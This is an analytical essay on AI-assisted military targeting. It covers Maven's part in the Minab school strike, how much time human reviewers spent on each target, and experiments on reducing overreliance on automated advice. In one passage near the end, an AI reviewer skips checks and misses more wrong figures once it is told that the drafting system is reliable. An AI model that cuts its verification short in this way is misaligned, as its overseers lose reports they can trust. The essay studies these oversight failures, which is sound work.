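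Little is publicly known about Maven's accuracy in the war either. In early tests, the system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In snow, the system's accuracy fell to 30 per cent. Those results are too old to show how well it worked in 2026.

### Who reviewed the targets

A proposed target traditionally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven is now used between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and judge how each one served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they used Maven to do much of this work in several minutes.

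Most of the reported time saving therefore came before the lawyers and commanders saw the list, so it is not evidence that they hurried. But it may have removed chances to notice a mistake, because a person used to handle each detection several times. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a Palantir video that staff used to work across eight or nine systems, "literally moving detections left and right" by hand.

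Some parts of the review are hard to speed up with better data. Summers explains that in British doctrine a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser on whether it should go ahead. A lawful strike might still anger an ally or turn a local community against the force, and no fixed rule determines whether those effects are acceptable.

Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Neither statement covers how much that person checks before deciding, so both would hold even if an officer approved a target after 20 seconds. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate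 levels of human judgment" but, as Lyngaas notes, leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

By the start of the war, the Pentagon had few specialist reviewers left to map where civilians were and suggest ways to strike that would endanger them less. Hegseth had cut several of these teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one.

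### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission also counted more than 150 dead, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children died.

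The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* recounts that President Trump at one point suggested Iran was to blame, but that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some of its personnel knew within hours that the strike was American.

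The same officials, who asked not to be named, gave the fullest account of the cause. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard when staff fed it into Maven, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

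The officials said that in the last days of February, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Some people at Central Command relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. None of the remaining civilian-harm specialists reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. Bloomberg adds that a review might not have caught the mistake.

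If the officials are right about Maven, this was an error of omission, because staff were relying on an alert that never came. More time would have helped only if staff had used it to check a source that did not contain the same mistake. Tracing Maven's entry back to the targeting database would have made the entry seem correct, because the database was wrong too, but recent imagery might have exposed the mistake within minutes. The tight deadline cannot explain why the database entry had stayed wrong for years, though it may have deprived staff of their last chance to correct it.

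Earlier reporting suggests a different failure, in which commanders overrode human warnings. In July 2026, Just Security cited reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same headquarters.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Paro and Yirak (2026), writing in the commentary newsletter *Palantalk*, report that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called Bloomberg's account inaccurate. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

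In November, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand went further than Palantir, saying there was "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in targeting in the Iran war, but that she needed to know this for a fact. The Iranian news agency ABNA24 reported her remarks in *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's sworn declaration about Grok, or with Cooper's confirmation that his forces were using advanced AI tools.

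The database already misclassified the school as a military site, so the published evidence does not show that an AI model made that mistake. It does indicate that Maven carried the error forward into a list of recommendations. People with access to the investigation say that staff hurried their review and trusted Maven too much, but they have not said how long anyone spent on this target. The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. This finding leaves open whether a deadline or trust in software weakened the verification.

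The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In late November the Pentagon had still not released it, and Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) noted that the United States had not acknowledged the strike.

### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026, a few days before Bloomberg's account appeared, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

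In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance and Joe Chapa, a research fellow at the university, all addressed approval by people who lack the time or information to challenge a recommendation. A reviewer may have one without the other. The Lavender officers say that nobody required them to open the intelligence. A reviewer of the Minab target who relied on the main database would not have seen the analyst's 2019 note, even with a whole day to review it.

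The testimony is an argument about what approval requires and does not measure what reviewers did. None of the five witnesses represented Central Command or Palantir, the organisations best placed to say how long reviews took. The hearing also covered how hard it can be to establish whether AI contributed to a decision.

Democratic lawmakers have since written to defence officials about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations, Briseño (2026) reported on 23 September in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. In late October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a briefing by 11 November that would cover its rules for keeping AI inputs and outputs. Their letter was mainly about the president's own use of chatbots, but according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, it also cited the Minab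 strike and a case in which the military prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

### Records that would show whether approval was real

The most obvious record is the time each person spent on each target. It would have to cover every stage, not only the commander's approval, and list each time separately, because an average can conceal large differences. If reviewers averaged 5 minutes per target across 100 targets, they may have spent 48 minutes on each of 10 targets and about 13 seconds on each of the other 90.

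Rejection rates would show whether reviewers ever said no. If a share p of nominations is wrong and reviewers reject a share r of all nominations, then the wrong nominations they approve make up at least

p − r

of the total. Suppose a system is right 90 per cent of the time, as the Israeli unit concluded about Lavender, and reviewers reject 2 per cent of its nominations. Even if every rejection is correct, at least 8 per cent of all nominations are both wrong and approved, or 80 in every 1,000. A high rejection rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be throwing out good nominations and letting bad ones through. Investigators would need to recheck a sample of both the rejected and the approved targets.

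Logged reasons would help if they mentioned something specific to the target. A reviewer who writes "building now has separate entrance, see image of 3 February" has evidently looked at the image, whereas "valid military target", repeated across a thousand approvals, could have been picked from a menu. Software can also log which files each reviewer opened and when. For Minab, that log could show whether anyone at Central Command opened an image taken after 2017 before approving the strike, and how long they kept it open.

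Neither military appears to have released any of these records. For Gaza, the public has a few officers' recollections and a reported accuracy rate from a sample that outsiders have not seen. For Iran, it has strike totals and unnamed officials' descriptions of an unpublished report. Some of the records may not exist. Hehir writes that when the Pentagon came under pressure to explain reportedly AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

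## Ways to protect checking when time is short

A log of review times can show afterwards whether officers checked a target. Other measures are meant to ensure that officers do check, or to help them make better use of the time available. Most of these measures take time themselves, and most of the evidence for them comes from experiments that did not vary the deadline. To compare how much time they take, suppose an officer has 60 minutes to review 20 items from an AI system. With no special measure, that allows 3 minutes per item.

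### Judging first and seeing the advice second

A headquarters can hide the system's answer until the officer has recorded their own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises earlier findings that such steps reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzles, time pressure increased over-reliance less when people answered before seeing the advice.

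Other results are less encouraging. The same summary cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing measures may sometimes worsen automation bias. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. Officers who feel that way may type anything to get past the step.

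If each first judgement takes 30 seconds, 20 items take up 10 of the officer's 60 minutes. Rushed first judgements are also poor. In the city council experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the people who got the chatbot late wrote the weakest 10-minute essays.

However, an officer can use even a poor judgement to decide which answers to check. If the earlier officer is right 70 per cent of the time in a hurry, the system is right 88 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 35 of 100 yes-or-no questions. On average, those disagreements include 8.4 of the system's 12 errors. An officer who checks only the disagreements therefore checks about a third of the answers and covers 70 per cent of the errors. The other 3.6 errors go unchecked because the officer and the system give the same wrong answer. There would be more of these if both had relied on the same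 faulty report.

### Showing the system's reasons and its confidence

Australian researchers have tested explanations with the task from Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, in which an aid recommends one of two uninhabited vehicles for a mission. The more transparent display also shows which vehicle the aid rates better on speed, fuel and the risk of discovery, and which conditions, such as rain, it took into account.

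In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster and found the work easier. They did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the clues they needed, such as a rain symbol missing from the aid's chart when the aid had overlooked rain.

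About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" confident (right 90 per cent of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60 per cent of the time). This information brought no overall benefit. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice. Someone choosing between two vehicles with no time to check should accept the advice at either confidence level, because even 60 per cent is better than guessing. Confidence information therefore helps mainly if people use it to decide which advice to spend time checking.

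Graded warnings may be more useful in a busy headquarters than they were in this experiment. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that in some studies where such warnings did help, participants had a second task at the same time and may have felt they had less time to verify. But the warnings can't reflect information the system lacks. A tool with no weather data may assign high confidence to a plan that cloud will ruin.

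Explanations can also reduce checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify an automated aid's advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. When a wrong decision would cost more, they verified more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice. When the aid was more transparent, they verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. They also no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count the time saved as a benefit, but a headquarters that wants officers to slow down for serious decisions might not.

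The effect of high stakes did not appear in a later experiment. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, again penalised mistakes more heavily on high-risk missions, but their 73 students used the advice no more accurately on those missions. Students could also choose to see the fuller display. They did so on 39 per cent of missions, but having the choice did not improve their decisions. When the researchers pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, they found that the fuller display led people to accept correct advice more often and made them more inclined to agree overall, but did not lead them to reject wrong advice more often.

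Showing reasons takes little time and often saves some. Even if reasons mostly make people agree with the advice, a headquarters worried about over-reliance would do better to choose what the display shows than to hide the reasons. Hiding them would give up a real gain, because most advice from a good system is correct, and would make errors harder to trace later. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. A link that opens the relevant drone image would probably meet that condition, while a paragraph about the enemy's intentions might not.

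### Prompts to slow down and check

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports a test of a reminder in the same vehicle task. When people's trust in the aid was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their use of the advice.

Like the studies of confidence information and decision risk, this one did not include time pressure as a condition. The 2024 experiment limited everyone to 25 seconds, but that was the longer limit in Tatasciore and Loft's earlier study. The earlier study varied the time limit and found that transparency did not make up for having less time.

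A prompt with specific content has worked better. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered multiple-choice questions or made medical diagnoses with a simulated AI adviser, and rated their trust in it out of 10 after each answer. When trust rose above 8, the adviser added one or two reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. In those cases, over-reliance fell by 10 to 23 per cent and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8 to 20 per cent. Showing such reasons every time helped less. When the adviser overstated its confidence, showing them every time left trusting users worse off than never showing them. Each group had only 20 to 30 people.

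If a prompt takes 10 seconds to read and appears on 5 of the 20 items, reading the prompts takes the officer less than a minute. Following them up takes longer, and a deadline that prevents this could undo their benefit. An officer who reads that a vehicle may be a fuel truck, but has no time to open the imagery, can only become more doubtful, and will reject good nominations along with bad ones. The officer could at least pass the item on marked "not verified", so that the commander knows it was approved without verification.

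A headquarters would also need a different trigger for the prompts, because asking for a trust score after every target is impractical and the US Army aviators' stated trust did not predict how much they used their automation. Ten approvals in a row without opening a source might be a better trigger.

### Fewer options, or a minimum time for each

A commander can protect review time by capping the number of options that reach the reviewer. Suppose a staff has 30 minutes to check ten AI plans, each with a 30 per cent chance of a serious fault. As in the earlier model, a check of t minutes finds an existing fault with probability 1 − e^(−0.1t). If the staff spends 3 minutes on each plan, a plan that passes still has a 24 per cent chance of a serious fault. If the commander caps the number at three, the staff can spend 10 minutes on each, and that chance falls to 14 per cent.

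The cap takes no extra time, but it leaves a 2.7 per cent chance that none of the three plans is sound, and more if they share a fault. It also gives a large part of the decision to whatever selects the three. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, imagines a case where aircraft have only minutes of fuel left and a screen is full of buildings. An AI highlights one, and the decision narrows to that building. To limit this, a staff could require the three plans to differ in approach, and have someone examine a few of the rejected plans at a quieter time.

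Another way to protect checking time is to disable the approval button for a set period. In one of the *Adjust for Trust* experiments, people whose trust was high had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could answer. They relied on the AI more appropriately and made better decisions. Earlier work that Tan and colleagues review suggests that an intermediate delay is best, because users skimmed when the delay was too short and found it a burden when it was too long.

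If an officer has an hour to check 20 items, a minimum wait of 10 seconds per item adds at most 3 minutes 20 seconds in total, and nothing on items the officer would have studied for longer anyway. A minimum of 3 minutes per item would use up the whole hour and prevent the officer from giving any item more time than another.

Longer minimum review times also assume that a reviewer who takes longer is checking more. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes 11,429 reviews of AI-written software by 400 repeat reviewers. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on the code fell by 22 per cent, yet the time until they finished a review grew about 3.5-fold. The paper interprets this as code waiting longer in a queue while reviewers inspected it less. Reviewers may also have learned that the code was usually good, which can't be ruled out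 because nobody counted the faults they missed. In either case, a rule based on elapsed time would have treated the later reviews as more careful. A headquarters could instead require the reviewer to open at least one original source, or to name the piece of evidence that settled the matter.

### Checking before the deadline

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that human oversight corrects errors less well in a crisis, when people must decide quickly with incomplete information. A staff can respond by moving work to a time when it is under less pressure. In the earlier model, a nine-minute check was worthwhile when each minute was worth 2 units, but only a two-minute check was worthwhile when each minute was worth 4.

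A staff that expects to need 100 targets could spend 30 minutes checking each one in the weeks before an operation, or 50 hours in all, and then 3 minutes on each just before the strike to look for changes. That leaves 5 hours of work near the deadline instead of 50. The staff can also agree its criteria in advance, such as how old an image may be and which findings stop a strike automatically. Officers then only have to read the date on an image, not debate whether its age matters. A limit on the age of site records might have led someone to look at recent images of the school in Minab.

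The error rate of a tool is another thing to check early. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses much the same model of checking and works out how many outputs someone must audit, with no errors found, before it is safe to stop. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is no higher than q, the number is

ln 20 / −ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q.

In the earlier example, an officer who valued a minute at 2 could reasonably stop checking if the tool erred no more than 4 per cent of the time. Showing that the error rate was this low would take 74 consecutive audits that found no errors, or more than 12 hours at 10 minutes each. Staff would have to repeat the audits for each new model, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of fielding new models within 30 days of release.

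Until they have such data, staffs do better to assume a high error rate. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 hours to fix. A staff that underestimates the tool's error rate tenfold loses up to 33.5 minutes per item, counting the later damage, while one that overestimates it tenfold loses about 7 minutes.

Criteria written in peacetime may not fit the war that follows, and a target that was military when it was checked may house refugees months later. An expiry date on each advance check reduces this danger, as does a rule that lets officers depart from the criteria if they record why.

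### Sorting items by consequence

The officer again has 20 items and 60 minutes. Each item has a 10 per cent chance of containing an error, and detection follows the same formula as before. An undetected error causes a loss of 500 in five of the items and 50 in the other fifteen, so the expected loss with no checking is 325.

| Minutes for each of the 5 serious items | Minutes for each of the 15 minor items | Expected loss avoided |
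|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 84 |
| 9 | 1 | 155 |
| 12 | 0 | 175 |

In the second row, spending nine minutes on each serious item finds 59 per cent of the errors in those items and avoids a loss of 148. Spending one minute on each minor item finds 10 per cent of the errors there and avoids another 7. The third row follows a principle of search theory, which Lijo takes from Koopman, that each minute should go where it achieves most. The first minute on a minor item avoids a loss of about 0.5. After 12 minutes on a serious item, another minute still avoids about 1.4, and the minor items are worth checking only once each serious item has had 23 minutes.

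All this depends on sorting the items correctly, and in the third row nobody would notice a serious item in the wrong pile. Spending one minute on each minor item gives the officer a chance to notice, but raises the expected loss by about 20. The 9-and-1 split can still help after some sorting mistakes. Each serious item swapped with a minor one reduces the loss avoided by 22, so with three of the five in the wrong pile the officer still avoids a loss of 88, slightly more than with equal shares. With four misplaced, the figure falls to 66. Sorting at half a minute per item takes 10 minutes, which isn't enough to cancel the gain. The officer could still give each serious item 10 minutes and avoid a loss of 158.

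In the vehicle experiments with varied stakes, the researchers decided which missions were high-risk. A staff has to judge the risk itself, and the error it needs to catch can distort that judgment. The targeting database listed the Minab school as a military facility, so a system that sorted targets by likely harm to civilians could have classed it as low-risk. Sorting is more reliable when it uses information from outside the system under review, such as a separate map of schools and hospitals. Checking a few low-risk targets at random would show how often the sorting fails.

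### Summers's case for redesigning oversight

All of these measures try to protect the review process that militaries already have. Summers thinks that process cannot keep up with AI targeting. He calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the Iran war, would leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This is true only if staff make the decisions one at a time. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each would have over 14 minutes per target. A military can therefore gain some time by adding reviewers, but not where every strike needs the same commander's judgement.

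Summers wants allied governments to keep oversight but redesign it, agreeing which judgements should remain human before the systems are fully integrated. His main example is whether a lawful strike is also wise. In his scenario, a wanted commander is about to leave a compound near an important cultural site while taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Killing him would be legal but would almost certainly end the talks, and Summers argues that no algorithm can settle whether the strike or the talks matter more.

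In the redesigned process, AI would also help the reviewers by finding relevant precedents, flagging allies' concerns and acting as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Summers admits that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time it saved, and that people tend to defer to sophisticated systems. In his view, the design must address both problems and keep a record that lets investigators reconstruct how the AI reached its recommendation.

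He offers no test of such a red team, and an experiment by Lijo gives some reason for caution. An AI model checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When Lijo told the model that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it was given the true rate. The share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5 per cent. AI reviewers, like people, can therefore skip checks when they believe a system is reliable. A red team that read the same outdated database as the targeting system would also miss the same errors.

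Critics object that any delay gives an advantage to an opponent who skips the check, an argument made in The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*. Summers accepts that Western forces must match their adversaries' capabilities. But he argues that democracies will never win by using force with fewer constraints, and that restraint holds their alliances and public support together. His argument concerns the long run and would be little help to a crew with 20 seconds to stop a missile.

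The objection is much weaker when the check doesn't delay the action. If an aircraft needs 40 minutes to reach its target, staff can do a ten-minute review during the flight without delaying the strike, as long as someone can still call it off. The objection is also weaker when the attacker chooses when to strike, as the United States did on the first day of the Iran war.

### An exercise to test the measures

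An exercise could test these measures on ordinary staff work. Teams of four officers would receive the same scenario and the same AI output over two days. The organisers would randomly assign teams to use a measure, such as sorting by consequence, or to work as usual. Within each group, some teams would work at a realistic wartime tempo and others would have twice as long. The teams with more time would show how many errors officers can catch when time is not short. If they missed as many errors as the faster teams, time pressure would not be the main reason officers miss them.

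Matching real time limits in a test is hard. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), law students had 10 minutes to review each debt-collection case, while real reviewers average about four. The paper warns that a shorter limit could have changed both how many faults the students found and how much time the AI appeared to save.

The organisers would plant perhaps 24 errors that the teams could catch with the information at hand. A late report might contradict a summary, for example, or a recommended strike might break a rule of engagement that had changed an hour earlier. The errors should be rare enough that teams don't expect one on every page. Software would log which sources each officer opened and for how long. Judges who did not know which team had written an order would count the errors left in it and the pieces of good AI output the team had rejected.

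The organisers could weigh the time a measure adds against the errors it prevents by using Lijo's break-even figure, which divides the difference in time by the difference in errors. If sorting adds 20 minutes to an order and reduces the errors that get through from 2 to 1.5, it is worth using whenever an error takes more than 40 minutes to correct.

Such a test needs many teams. Suppose teams working as usual catch 60 per cent of the planted errors and the measure raises this to 75 per cent. If every error were independent, about 150 errors per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But some teams are more careful than others, so results within a team are correlated. With 24 errors per team and a modest correlation of 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 23 × 0.1, or 3.3. That makes nearly 500 errors, or 21 teams, per group at the wartime tempo alone.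 A staff college could assemble 42 small teams over several courses, but few armies could spare 42 brigade staffs. A full-scale version would therefore probably have each staff work both with and without the measure, on different scenarios.
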